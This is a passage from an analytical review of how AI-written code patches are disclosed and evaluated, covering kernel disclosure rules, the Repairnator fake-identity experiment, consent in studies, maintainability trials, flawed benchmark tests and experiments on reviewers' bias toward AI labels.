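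In October the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping the tag. Fellow developer Laurent Pinchart answered that clear expectations are useful even when some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objected to restricting particular tools and said that developers should understand their code, whatever they used to write it. By early November the Linux kernel's guidance for contributors, *AI Coding Assistants*, no longer asked for the tag. It still makes the person who submits a patch responsible for reviewing any AI-generated code in it. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, according to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), but contributors can explain this in the message that introduces it.

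Kernel maintainers often review patches without knowing whether an AI helped write them, so blind review is less artificial than supporters of disclosure suggest. A blind study is much less realistic for developers who review their own agents' output.

The missing tags also cause trouble for researchers who use tags to compare AI and human work. If AI had helped with 40% of the kernel changes and contributors had tagged only 10% of all changes, a third of the untagged changes (30 out of every 90) would involve AI, and researchers would be counting them as human work.

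### Repairnator and its fake engineer

In 2018, a group of researchers managed to combine a hidden source with completely ordinary review. They did it by lying to the maintainers.

Monperrus, Urli and colleagues (2018), in *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator*, describe a bot that watched open-source projects on GitHub for failed tests and tried to fix the code before a human did. Repairnator used automatic repair methods that predate today's language models. The researchers wanted to show that its patches could compete with human ones. They expected maintainers to hold a bot to a higher standard, citing earlier work in which engineers accepted identical contributions less readily from bots than from people. They therefore submitted the patches as "Luc Esape", supposedly a software engineer in their lab. They gave him a profile picture and made him look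 like an eager junior developer.

*How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli and Seinturier, 2018) reports on a program repair bot that analysed 11,523 test failures from 1,609 projects between February and December 2017. The bot could reproduce 3,551 of the failures and found 15 patches that made the tests pass. None met the researchers' standard, because each either came after the human fix or was of low quality, passing the tests only by coincidence.

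The second attempt, from January to June 2018, went better, and maintainers merged five of the bot's patches. In one case, on 12 January, a project's automatic build, which compiles the code and runs the tests, failed at 12:30. Repairnator detected the failure at 13:08 and had a patch by 13:18. A team member checked the patch and submitted it at 13:35. The developer merged it at 14:10 with thanks and some surprise, having thought the bug was already fixed.

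These five successes depended partly on people. A team member quickly checked each patch and proposed it to the maintainers only if it was not obviously defective. The team also wrote the short message that accompanied each patch, as *Explainable Software Bot Contributions* (Monperrus, 2019) explains. The experiment shows that a bot with human help could produce a few patches that maintainers wanted. It can't show whether the disguise helped, because the team submitted no comparable patches under a bot's name.

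The researchers later revealed Luc's identity on each submitted change "for sake of ethics". Monperrus told Ardell (2018) that some engineers were very impressed and others found the patches basic. An anonymous commenter in *A bot has been finding bugs and submitting patches for them*, a forum thread, accused the team of fraud and claimed that maintainers had accepted the patches only once the team started lying. The timeline doesn't support that claim, since the 2017 patches were late or poor. Another commenter replied that people write terrible code too, and that maintainers have to judge every patch on its merits.

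That reply works if maintainers care only about the quality of the code. But the maintainers of Eclipse Ditto, which received one of the five patches, also needed to know the source for legal reasons. The project accepts changes only from people who have signed a licence agreement. A bot can't sign one, and Monperrus and colleagues admitted that they did not know who owned its work.

Monperrus eventually came close to supporting disclosure. In the 2019 paper, he wrote that "a good conversation is never anonymous" and proposed that bots have their own names, explain their patches and answer reviewers' questions.

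### Withholding the source and lying about it

Organisers of a blind study can tell volunteers in advance that they will not be told who made each patch, so anyone who agrees to take part has consented to not knowing. METR's study did this with the maintainers it recruited.

A false label is harder to justify. Participants can agree to a study in which some information may be untrue, but the organisers can't describe the lie in advance without ruining the experiment. They have to debrief participants afterwards, explain what was false and why they said it, and offer to delete the participants' answers. Without a debriefing, a participant who found serious faults in a human-written patch falsely labelled as AI-written may go on distrusting AI code because of it.

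The maintainers who reviewed Luc's patches were given a false identity for Luc and corrected later, but they had no chance to refuse. The Linux kernel project would not allow this today. Its *Researcher Guidelines* let anyone study the project's public code and messages, but before any experiment on developers' behaviour, researchers must fully disclose it to the developers and get their explicit agreement. Under the guidelines, sending patches to developers counts as interacting with them.

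The kernel developers had reason to state this explicitly. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had studied whether they could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software through "hypocrite commits", changes with deliberately introduced bugs. *Automatic Detecting Unethical Behavior in Open-source Software Projects* (2023) reports that Linux developers called this unethical and a waste of reviewers' time. The project banned the entire university from contributing, according to *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software* (2023). Repairnator's patches were meant to fix bugs, so the potential harm was much smaller, but in both cases maintainers did unpaid work for an experiment they had not agreed to join.

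Some researchers still defend experiments without consent. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) describes an experiment that artificially raised the popularity figures of real software packages to see whether this attracted users. The paper argues that asking first would have destroyed the experiment's realism and that the possible harms were small and brief, but acknowledges that the maintainers' lack of consent remained a concern even though the manipulation had no effect. This defence is weaker for patches, because a maintainer has to spend time reviewing each one and may end up responsible for the code.

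A project's disclosure rules also apply to researchers. A study that secretly submitted AI patches to Deno would break its policy, and Zig would not accept such patches even if they were labeled. Hora and colleagues also counted 26 bans on fully autonomous agents, so a person may have to take responsibility for each patch. The end of the Assisted-by tag does not permit covert experiments on the kernel, because the rule on consent is separate.

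Researchers could instead ask a project's maintainers to agree to receive some study patches over the next six months without being told which ones they are. The project would have to waive its disclosure rule for those patches, and the maintainers might review everything more carefully for a while. That would make the study somewhat less realistic, but researchers would not have to invent a human contributor like Luc Esape.

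### When to tell the evaluators

If organisers tell evaluators the source of a patch before they judge it, the verdict resembles those in projects where reviewers are reliably told the source. But the organisers can't tell how much of the verdict comes from the patch and how much from the source label.

Telling evaluators afterwards that an AI made the artifact keeps their verdicts blind and still lets them learn what they reviewed. The organisers should wait until everyone has finished. If they reveal the source after each patch, evaluators will learn what AI work looks like and recognise later patches, and someone who finishes early may talk to someone who hasn't started. Never telling evaluators produces the same data and makes it easier to use them in another blind study, but it leaves them ignorant of what they took part in, or misinformed if they were given a false label.

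The organisers can also collect both kinds of verdict from the same people. In a two-stage design, evaluators rate the patches blind, learn the source, and rate them again. Suppose the ten maintainers score the ten human and ten AI patches out of 10. A second group of maintainers also scores them twice but never learns the source. The average scores, again invented, might be:

| | Blind score | Score after learning the source | Change | Change in the group that never learned it |
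|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 7.0 | 7.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| AI patches | 6.6 | 6.0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The gap between human and AI patches grows from 0.4 points to 1.1, so learning the source added 0.7. The second group's scores fell by 0.2 for both sources, perhaps because people notice more faults on a second reading. After adjusting the first group's changes for this fall, we find that the label lowered the AI patches' scores by 0.4 points and raised the human patches' scores by 0.3. Without the second group, the organisers could still calculate the total of 0.7, as long as a second reading affects both sources equally, but they could not tell how much came from lower AI scores and how much from higher human scores.

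The 0.7 may be too low. A maintainer who gave a patch 7 and now wants to give it 5 has to accept that the first score was careless or that the second is prejudiced, so it is more comfortable to leave the 7 alone. Maintainers who realise that the study is about bias have another reason not to change their scores. In the experiment by Iannone and colleagues, participants chose a patch, heard who had supposedly written it and chose again. That experiment may have understated people's willingness to switch for the same reason. Some participants may instead change their scores because they think the researchers expect it.

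To check for this, the organisers could give a third group the true labels from the start. If that group's gap is 1.5 points, the label added 1.1 points to the blind gap of 0.4, compared with 0.7 in the two-stage design. A wish to appear consistent could explain the difference, but so could the way people read. Someone who knows the source at the start can search the whole patch with it in mind, while someone who learns it later may barely look at the code again.

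The two-stage design also misses the effect of what the maintainers had already guessed. If they recognised most of the AI patches while scoring them blind, they will learn little from the label and hardly change their scores, however prejudiced they are. Asking them to guess each patch's source just before the organisers reveal it would show whether this had happened.

### Whether the label helps or prejudices

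A lower score after the label appears could mean that the maintainer is prejudiced or that the label led them to a real fault. To tell which, the organisers can ask for a reason whenever a maintainer changes a score, and have someone else check every newly reported fault. If most of the faults are real, that looks like good evidence that disclosure improves review.

Those who prefer blinding reply that checking the reported faults can't correct for the ones evaluators missed. Suppose each set of ten patches contains five faults. The maintainers distrust AI and search its patches harder, so they find four faults there and only two in the human patches. A second expert would confirm all six, but the AI patches would still appear to have twice as many faults as the human ones.

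Knowledge about AI code also goes out of date. A reviewer who learned the typical faults of 2025 models may look for them in patches from newer models that rarely make them, and miss the faults those models do make. Even models of the same period differ, as METR's maintainers found, so knowing that an AI wrote a patch gives a reviewer only a rough idea of where its faults will be.

Evaluators can also use what they know about AI faults without knowing which patches an AI wrote. In the example with duplicated code and forgotten special cases, the organisers could ask the maintainers to check every patch for both. The maintainers would then find all ten faults, five from each source, without seeing a label. This would take about twice as long, and maintainers with a queue of patches may not have the time. To learn whether its disclosure rule helps such maintainers, a project will have to test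 them with the labels on and the usual time limits. Blind review with both checks is fairer for comparing the patches themselves.

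## The case for measuring later use instead of asking for opinions

A maintainer who calls a patch hard to maintain is predicting that the next person to change that code will have trouble. Supporters of the third view would rather give somebody the next change to make and record how long the work takes, what mistakes the person makes and how good the code is afterwards.

For example, ten developers could add a feature on top of an AI patch while ten others add the same feature on top of a human patch for the same problem. If the first group takes 30% longer, the organisers can tell that the AI patch is harder to maintain without asking for opinions. Prejudice against AI can lower a rating directly, but it can affect completion time only by changing how people work. Developers who distrust code may spend an hour rereading it, so the organisers have reason to hide the source here too.

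### Questions about patches in 2012

In *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability* (2012), Fry, Landau and Weimer applied this idea to patches from GenProg, an early program that repaired bugs by evolving changes to the existing code. They defined maintainability as how quickly and accurately people can answer the questions developers ask when maintaining code.

The researchers recruited 41 students and 116 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They excluded anyone who answered less than 34.7% of the questions correctly, which left 102 participants. The study used 32 real bugs and 40 patches from open-source C programs.

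Each participant saw 23 extracts of 50 lines. Each extract contained either the original bug, a human patch or a machine-made patch, and nobody saw the same bug twice. A typical question asked what value a variable had on a certain line, or what had to be true for the program to reach that line. Participants had no time limit but were told not to run the code.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of patch, but time did. Compared with the original buggy code, participants took 20.9% longer to reach a correct answer with human patches that the projects had kept, and 10.6% less time with machine patches that came with automatically written comments. They therefore took about a quarter less time with the machine patches than with the human ones (about 89 seconds against 121, if the original code took 100). Fry and colleagues give the difference as 31.5%, which is the sum of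 the two percentages. The difference was only just significant (p slightly below 0.05).

The comments may account for this result. A second program wrote them to describe what each machine patch changed, while the human patches had only the message, if any, that the developer wrote when submitting the change. Without the added comments, the machine patches were slightly less maintainable than the human ones. Fry and colleagues did not add such comments to the human patches, because they wanted to compare a fully automatic process with a fully manual one. Human patches might have been just as maintainable with them.

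### Did the ratings predict performance?

After each question, participants also rated how maintainable the code was. These ratings barely correlated with their accuracy (0.13) or time (−0.04), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

Participants also misjudged what helped them. Thirty-five of them said descriptive variable names were important, but such names did not help to predict correct answers. For one tidy, well-commented extract, 20% of the answers were correct, compared with an average of 57.2%. For another extract, which had no comments and terse names, 75% were correct.

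This is the best evidence in the study for the third view. If experts' ratings are equally poor, hiding the source would reduce bias but still leave a poor measure. But the participants were students and a mixed group of internet users who had never seen these programs and did not have to change any code. A project's own maintainers may judge its code much better. One question about one line is also a crude test of an extract, because an unusually easy or hard question would weaken the correlation even if the rating was sensible.

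### A trial in two phases

In the first phase of *Echoes of AI*, developers added a feature to a small program with or without AI assistance. In the second, different developers extended the resulting programs without AI.

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2024) published the plan for their study, *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?*, in advance. They started from the idea that maintainable code is easy for someone other than its author to understand and change. Programmers remember why they wrote each line, so they may find even their own bad code easy to extend.

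Using the same people would also mix up two effects of AI. Developers may struggle to extend their own AI-assisted code because it is poor or because they never understood it. The RDEL newsletter article *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* describes an experiment in which developers struggled to explain code they had written twenty minutes earlier. When they wrote a set of tests with AI, the median score for completeness rose from 42.5 to 100, but the median score for "ownership" of the code fell from 100% to 67%. A two-phase trial doesn't measure this loss of understanding, because the second developer starts with no knowledge of the code, whether or not it was written with AI.

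Bringing in new developers also makes random assignment possible. The researchers gave each one a randomly chosen solution from the first phase, so good and bad developers were equally likely to receive AI-assisted code.

The program was a recipe website of about 2,000 lines of Java, which the researchers had deliberately written badly. First-phase developers added a filter for total cooking time and fixed a planted bug. Second-phase developers added a filter for cost per serving. Of the 449 people who signed up, 76 completed the first task (39 with AI and 37 without) and 75 completed the second (40 extending AI-assisted code and 35 extending code written without AI). About 95% of those who finished were professional developers.

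The second-phase developers did not know whether AI had helped to write the code they worked on, according to a summary of the video *We Studied 150 Developers Using AI (Here's What's Actually Changed...)* by Farley (2026), one of the researchers. They had volunteered for a study called "Software Development with AI Assistants", so they may have wondered. The questionnaire at the end had no question asking them to guess whether AI had been used.

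The main results were:

| Outcome of the second phase | AI-assisted code | Other code | Difference (95% interval) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) | δ = −0.08 |
| Mean CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) | d = 0.28 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) | δ = 0.09 |
| Mean self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) | d = −0.21 |

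CodeHealth is an automatic score that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to work with. Test coverage is the share of lines that the program's tests run. The effect size *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The effect size *δ* compares random pairs of developers, one from each group. A *δ* of −0.08 for time means that a developer working on AI-assisted code would finish before a developer working on other code about 54% of the time.

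None of the four differences was statistically significant. The interval for time ranges from AI assistance cutting the next developer's time by about half to adding about a fifth. The researchers had wanted 128 people in the second phase, and they treat the result as evidence only against large effects. The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because the 75 developers started from only 51 different solutions and the tests treated their results as independent.

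A second analysis accounted for the first developer's skill in Java and experience with AI. For code by habitual AI users, AI assistance reduced the next developer's time by an estimated 12.6%, with an interval from a 46% reduction to a 33% increase. The estimated gain in CodeHealth was small, at 0.10 points (0.02 to 0.19), and less than the 0.16-point gain from having a first developer with advanced rather than beginner Java skills. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, which employs the lead researcher.

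The measurements were partly subjective. Almost half of the participants in the two phases did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers asked them to estimate their working time and used the estimates they received. Participants also had different ideas of when the job was done. One spent 13 hours, much of it tidying the code, while another thought the actual changes had taken less than five minutes. Random assignment should balance such differences on average, but with groups of 40 and 35 they add a lot of noise.

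### What "written with AI" meant

In *Echoes of AI*, developers produced the treated code using AI. Most used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor in late 2024, and nobody handed the entire task to an autonomous agent. Of the 39 solutions, 17 came from developers who consulted the AI for almost every statement, 10 from those who used it often and 12 from those who used it sometimes. The developers could reject bad suggestions and repair the rest before anyone else saw the code.

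The result can help a team judge whether a colleague's use of such tools will cause trouble for the next person to work on the code. It provides little evidence about code that an agent writes and nobody edits.

The study also does not isolate the effect of the AI. The researchers let first-phase developers work as they preferred, because people who like AI might use it even when told not to. The AI group contained more Java beginners and fewer advanced Java developers. Random assignment in the second phase could not correct for this difference, because it only made the people who received the code comparable. If less skilled developers wrote worse code, that could have hidden a benefit of the AI. The second analysis adjusts for skill, but it relies on developers' ratings of themselves on a three-point scale.

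### Costs that build up slowly

Critics of short trials argue that poor code does most of its damage over years. Suppose every AI-assisted change makes the next change take 3% longer. A trial with one handover would almost certainly miss this, but after 20 changes, the next one would take 1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81 times as long as the first.

Code volume could have this kind of effect. One participant in *Echoes of AI* used AI to add 10,788 lines to the 2,000-line program, most of them comments, tests and a large styling library. The solution still had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase, because the score is an average over files and is not lowered by the total amount of code. The researchers name bloat as a major risk.

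Supporters of measurement can add a third and fourth developer to the chain, or follow real projects. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) followed real projects, using about six months of data. Developers and agents changed AI-generated files less often than human-written ones, and the changes were smaller. People did about 83% of this maintenance. The AI-generated files may have changed less because they were good, because hardly anyone used them, or because developers found them too hard to understand. Field data can't show which explanation is right, because developers on real projects choose which files to change. A trial can, because every participant has to make the same change, but it is hard to keep one running for six months.

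An expert's opinion has the same problem. A maintainer who reads a patch today can consider the long-term difficulties it may cause, but is still guessing at them.

### When the next developer is an AI

The second-phase developers worked without AI, which fewer and fewer developers do. Code that is awkward for a person might be easy for an agent, or the reverse.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, compared agent and human code by having agents do the later development. They took tasks from four coding benchmarks, removed the contents of some functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the new version only if it passed the project's existing tests and had not already solved the next task. The same AI model then attempted that next task once on the agent's version and once on the original human code.

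The models succeeded less often on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, more often in 3, and equally often in 1. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. When a model succeeded at a task with only one version of the code, that was the human version 64% of the time. Each model attempted each task only once per version, and one benchmark contributed just 16 tasks, so individual results are noisy. The models date from 2025 and early 2026.

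This looks worse for AI than the trial with people, but the two studies tested different things. Here an agent wrote the earlier code alone, and an agent also extended it. Patel and colleagues did not include human developers extending agent code, because they would have had to recruit too many.

Standard measures of length and complexity in the earlier code did not predict which version would succeed. But when the agent had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors, the odds that the human version would be the successful one were 1.83 times as high.

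That finding may mean that the changes made the code harder to extend, but the comparison may also have favored the human code. The tests for the next task came from developers who were working with the human code. If a test expects the exact kind of error that the human code reports, an equally sensible alternative will fail. The models may also have seen the human code during training, which would make that code easier for them to extend.

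*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) provides some evidence that the principles that make code easier for people to maintain also help agents. If so, trials with human developers are still informative about agents, though the study does not show whether the benefits accumulate over a project's life.

### Tests that reject good code and pass bad code

Running automated tests is much cheaper than recruiting a second developer. Patel and colleagues used tests to decide whether a task had succeeded, and *Echoes of AI* used them to decide which solutions counted. But tests can pass faulty code and fail correct code.

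OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark the company had recommended. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers investigated these with the help of AI agents and judged 200 to be broken. In a separate review of the flagged tasks by software engineers, five to a task, the count was 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

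Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked too little of the requested feature and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review that used AI agents. Other tasks had instructions that were misleading or left out something the tests required.

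The two kinds of error can cancel out in the overall score. Suppose that 60 of 100 patches are correct, and the tests reject 12 of those but pass 12 of the incorrect ones. The score is still 60%, although 24 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. The errors may not cancel out in a comparison between human and AI work, because programmers often write the tests to fit the human solution.

Better tests would reduce these errors, but they would still miss faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the poor code quality that METR's maintainers found in some passing patches.

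OpenAI also needed expert opinion to find the faults. Its engineers formed their own view of each task before they consulted the automatic analysis. Once experts have checked a test, it can be used to evaluate any number of patches. But a new patch may fail for a reason they didn't foresee, and somebody then has to read the patch to find out whether it or the test is wrong.

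## Whether an AI label changes experts' judgements of the same code

Researchers who measure later use still need experts to read patches at some point, and those experts will often know or suspect that an AI was involved. Several teams have tested whether that knowledge alone changes reviewers' conclusions.

### How to isolate the effect of a label

The researchers show all reviewers the same piece of code, but tell some that an AI wrote it and the others that a person did. The label effect is the average rating under the AI label minus the average under the human label. The code is identical, so its quality can't explain a difference. The researchers assign the labels at random, so strict and lenient reviewers are equally likely to end up in either group.

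Each reviewer can also judge several pieces of code, some under each label. Every piece must then appear under both labels across the experiment, because otherwise the AI label might by chance go to the worst code. This design needs fewer reviewers because it compares each reviewer's ratings under one label with their ratings under the other. Reviewers see each piece only once, so they have no earlier rating to defend, unlike in two-stage disclosure.

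At least one of the two labels must be false, since the same code can't have been written both with and without AI. Researchers who don't want to lie can compare a true label with no label.

The design can vary a second attribute of the author at the same time. Gai, Hou and Tu did this in *Competence Penalty Is a Barrier to the Adoption of New Technology* (2025). They asked 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company to judge identical Python code. Each engineer learned that the author was a man or a woman, who had or had not used AI, and rated the author's competence on an 11-point scale. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, gives the overall averages and the size of the drop for each gender. If the four groups were the same size, their averages must have been about:

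| Supposed author | Without AI | With AI | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 6.98 | 6.57 | −0.41 |
| Woman | 6.63 | 5.80 | −0.83 |
| Average | 6.80 | 6.18 | −0.62 |

Each column contains equal numbers of men and women, so the author's gender can't explain the drop of 0.62. Similarly, AI use can't explain the lower ratings given to women, because each row contains both kinds of label.

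In the table, the AI label lowered the scores women received by about twice as much as those men received, a difference of 0.42 points. This difference is less certain than the overall drop and could be due to chance. The published test result implies a standard error of about 0.12 for the overall effect and therefore about 0.25 for the difference between men and women.

### Two experiments with students

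The first such experiments in software came before today's AI models, and their machine author was an automatic repair tool. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, showed 37 computer science students 60 small, human-written changes to open-source projects. Before each change, the student saw a picture of its supposed author (a man, a woman or a computer) for five seconds, then had 25 seconds to read the change and accept or reject it. Each change had a different author label in each of the experiment's two versions. The students did this in a brain scanner that also tracked their eyes.

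Participants accepted 78.0% of the changes labelled as a machine's, 79.7% of those shown with a man's picture and 84.4% of those shown with a woman's. The three rates differ by more than chance would usually produce, and Huang and colleagues conclude that people are about 4% less likely to accept a machine's changes than the average for men and women. The gap between the machine and men alone is only 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points if all 1,722 decisions were independent. Most of the evidence for a difference therefore comes from the high acceptance rate for women.

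The experiment was also too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. An 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference would require roughly 1,600 decisions under each label, and Huang and colleagues had about 570.

The brain scans add little on this question. The researchers used them to study how men and women reviewed code by men and by women, and a program identified the reviewer's gender from the scans with about 69% accuracy. The eye-tracking data, usable for 24 students, showed no significant effect of the author label on overall measures such as the number of times a student's gaze settled.

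Afterwards the researchers asked the students how the machine's changes compared with the human ones. The students made 23 remarks that the machine's changes were worse and 8 that they were better. One student found them "more confusing and harder to read". There was no real difference between the two, although the question invited the students to name one.

Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, gave reviewers more time. Ten students each reviewed six patches to a Java charting library, with up to ten minutes per patch and access to the whole project. A repair tool had written two of the patches and people had written the other four. For each student, the researchers credited three randomly chosen patches to the tool and the other three to a human developer.

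The students accepted 60% of the patches labelled as machine-written and 52% of those labelled as human-written. With only about 30 reviews per label, that gap is not evidence of a difference. The students spent almost exactly the same time on both, but they looked more at the tests when they thought a machine had written the patch and more at the surrounding code when they thought a person had.

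In a questionnaire at the end, the ten students rated the human-labelled patches higher for readability and style, but they rated the machine-labelled patches higher for overall quality and were more comfortable giving a critical task to the machine. The results are tentative because the sample is so small, but they suggest that a label can raise one rating and lower another. An experiment that asked only about overall quality, or only about readability, would have missed this.

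### Two experiments with engineers

Gai and colleagues' experiment is much larger and concerns a person who uses AI. Rated competence fell from 6.80 to 6.18, about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.31). Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, summarise this as a 9% fall.

Nearly all of the fall in ratings came from engineers who did not use the company's AI coding assistant. They rated supposed AI users 0.90 points (0.46 standard deviations) lower, while the penalty from engineers who did use it was not significant (0.02 standard deviations). Men who did not use the assistant gave the largest penalty, 1.79 points, to women who supposedly did.

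Butler and colleagues tested whether the penalty would appear in a workplace where nearly everyone uses AI. In October and November 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four pieces of code, giving 1,788 reviews. Three pieces came from earlier research and contained deliberate bugs. The fourth was a tic-tac-toe game written by an AI, with no deliberate bugs.

Each piece of code appeared to come from one of four fictional colleagues with gender-neutral names. Two were Level 1 engineers, the most junior grade, and two were Principal engineers. The message accompanying the code ended by stating either that the author had used AI to help generate it or that no AI was involved. Every participant saw one author of each kind, and the researchers randomly assigned the pieces of code to the authors.

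After each review, participants rated the code's quality, readability and security, how capable its author was, and how far words such as "skillful" and "lazy" applied. Butler and colleagues combined these answers into scores measured in standard deviations. The AI label changed the author's competence score by −0.034, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to +0.061, so the data are compatible with a small penalty, a smaller bonus or no effect. On this scale, the penalty in Gai and colleagues' experiment would be about −0.28, and the smaller penalty for men in that experiment would be about −0.19. Both are outside the interval.

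The author's seniority did change the ratings. For the same code, reviewers rated the author's competence 0.178 higher and the code itself 0.148 higher when the author was a Principal engineer. They thought the junior authors' code was worse, less readable and less secure. This held for both junior and senior reviewers. The author's seniority did not affect whether reviewers recommended hiring the author or how many comments they wrote.

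The seniority result shows that labels could influence these engineers, and that the ratings were sensitive enough to detect a modest label effect. Butler and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, but the AI result stayed the same when they left out the AI-written game.

### The code and its author

Engineers in Gai and colleagues' experiment rated a code author as 9% less competent when the code was labelled as written with AI. LeadDev misreported this as a 9% lower rating of the code. Ratings of the code averaged 7.02 and 6.90 under the two labels, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.265). That result is compatible with anything from no effect to a gap of about a third of a point, so it rules out a penalty on the code as large as the penalty on the author.

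Someone can reasonably rate an engineer lower when an AI helped write the code, without rating the code itself lower. Excellent code is weaker evidence of the engineer's skill if an AI wrote part of it. Participants credited AI-assisted engineers with less than half the work, about 40% for men and 35% for women. That difference doesn't explain why women's ratings fell more than men's, however, because the gender gap remained after Gai and colleagues accounted for it.

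The penalty on the author matters to a manager deciding whom to promote, but experts in a blind evaluation of software judge the code. On ratings of the code, the experiments' results differ less than their headlines suggest. Butler and colleagues also found no effect of the AI label on these ratings. For the three pieces of code from earlier research, the estimated effect was +0.019 standard deviations (p = 0.734).

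In a third large experiment, reported in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed code revision that supposedly came from a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did, with developers accepting more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Rahman and colleagues summarise the experiment in their review of earlier research.

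The main evidence that an AI label changes judgements is the security experiment by Iannone and colleagues, where participants abandoned their chosen patch more often after hearing that an AI had written it. Some said they preferred human work. Most did not mention the source when explaining their final choice, and those who did were more likely to switch.

Unlike in the others, participants in that experiment had to choose between two patches, which probably matters. A slight preference for human work can decide a close choice but might change a rating on a five-point scale too little to notice. A maintainer deciding whether to accept a single patch is somewhere between these two cases.

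Reviewers' own accounts suggest a much larger effect. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 43.9% of practitioners said they would block an AI-authored change if some doubt remained after review, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked how willing reviewers were to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. For each of eight kinds of change, respondents who rated the AI version lower than the human one outnumbered those who rated it higher. The gap was widest for refactoring (rewriting code without changing what it does), where 146 rated the AI version lower and 21 higher.

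These answers probably overstate the effect of the label. The question about AI always came second, which invites people to give a different answer, and its wording also mentioned extra explanation from a human. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* therefore treats the differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship. Survey respondents also see no code, and may imagine a bad change.

In the example with ten maintainers, this evidence suggests that an AI label will probably not change a patch's average rating by much. The evidence is less reassuring for pairwise comparisons. If the maintainers do mark AI work down, they can also do so in a blind study whenever they recognise it.

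### Why the results from the two companies differ

The disagreement over the author's competence still needs an explanation. The two experiments with engineers differ in several ways at once:

| | Gai and colleagues | Butler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Large Chinese technology company | Microsoft |
| Use of AI | 41% of engineers had tried the company's assistant after a year | 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code at least occasionally |
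| Supposed author | A man or a woman, with or without AI | Junior or senior, with or without AI |
| Ratings from each participant | One author | Four authors, two with each AI label |
| Effect on rated competence | −0.31 standard deviations | No detectable effect |

#### Familiarity with AI

Butler and colleagues favour this explanation. The penalties that Gai and colleagues found among users and non-users can predict the average penalty at Microsoft, where only 2.2% of participants never used AI to generate code. If those few applied a penalty of 0.46 and everybody else applied 0.02, the average would be about 0.03. Butler and colleagues found 0.034. The interval is wide, so the close match is partly luck, but the prediction could have been wrong.

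Engineers at the Chinese company chose whether to use the assistant, so we can't conclude that using AI removes the prejudice. Those who thought it was a crutch may have avoided it and also looked down on colleagues who used it. In a separate survey of 919 engineers, Gai and colleagues found that 61% of those who expected little damage to their reputation had adopted the tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a lot. Attitudes may therefore come before use. To find out, a company could give an AI assistant to a random half of a group of engineers who had never used one, wait six months and then have everyone rate the same code.

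A further difficulty is that the students in the security experiment tended to move towards the patch with the human label, even though they took part in 2025 and early 2026, when most computing students had presumably used AI. Iannone and colleagues did not ask how much the participants used AI, so this is only a hint.

#### An autonomous machine or a person with an assistant

A reviewer might accept a colleague who uses AI and still distrust a program that works alone, because the colleague has presumably checked the code and will take responsibility for it. This could help explain why the students in the brain scanner were slightly less favourable to the machine, since their label mentioned no human. It can't explain why the results differed between the two companies, because both experiments described a person who had used AI.

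The distinction limits what the large experiments show, because neither Gai and colleagues nor Butler and colleagues tested a label that credits an entire change to a coding agent. Butler and colleagues also note that their label was an ordinary sentence, whereas agents such as Claude Code now add a standard line that lists the AI as a co-author. Reviewers may react differently to that line.

#### A label that nobody noticed

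At Microsoft, part of the difference between the effects of the AI label and the author's job title could come from how easy they were to see. The AI label was one sentence in a short message, with no icon or highlighting, so some people may not have read it. The job title was in a header that stayed on the screen, next to a name and a photo.

Butler and colleagues searched the optional written feedback for words such as "AI" and "Copilot" rather than asking participants whether they had noticed the AI label. They found such words in 28 of 238 comments on code with the AI label and 7 of 236 comments on the other code. At least some participants had read the label, but most who read it would have had no reason to mention it.

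By a rough calculation, more than half of the participants would have had to overlook the label for Gai and colleagues' penalty of 0.28 to be hidden in these data. If half noticed the label and applied the full penalty, and the rest applied none, the average penalty would be 0.14, but the interval allows for at most 0.13. This isn't impossible, but after every review the questionnaire asked participants to look at the message, which gave them a reason to read it more carefully the next time.

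That question was supposed to check whether participants had noticed the author's seniority, but only 48.1% of the answers matched the title on the screen. Butler and colleagues think participants took it as asking how senior the author seemed, because the answers correlated much more strongly with the ratings of the code (0.41) than the real titles did (0.09). The safest check is a plain factual question at the end, such as which of the four authors had used AI.

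#### Differences between the companies and the procedures

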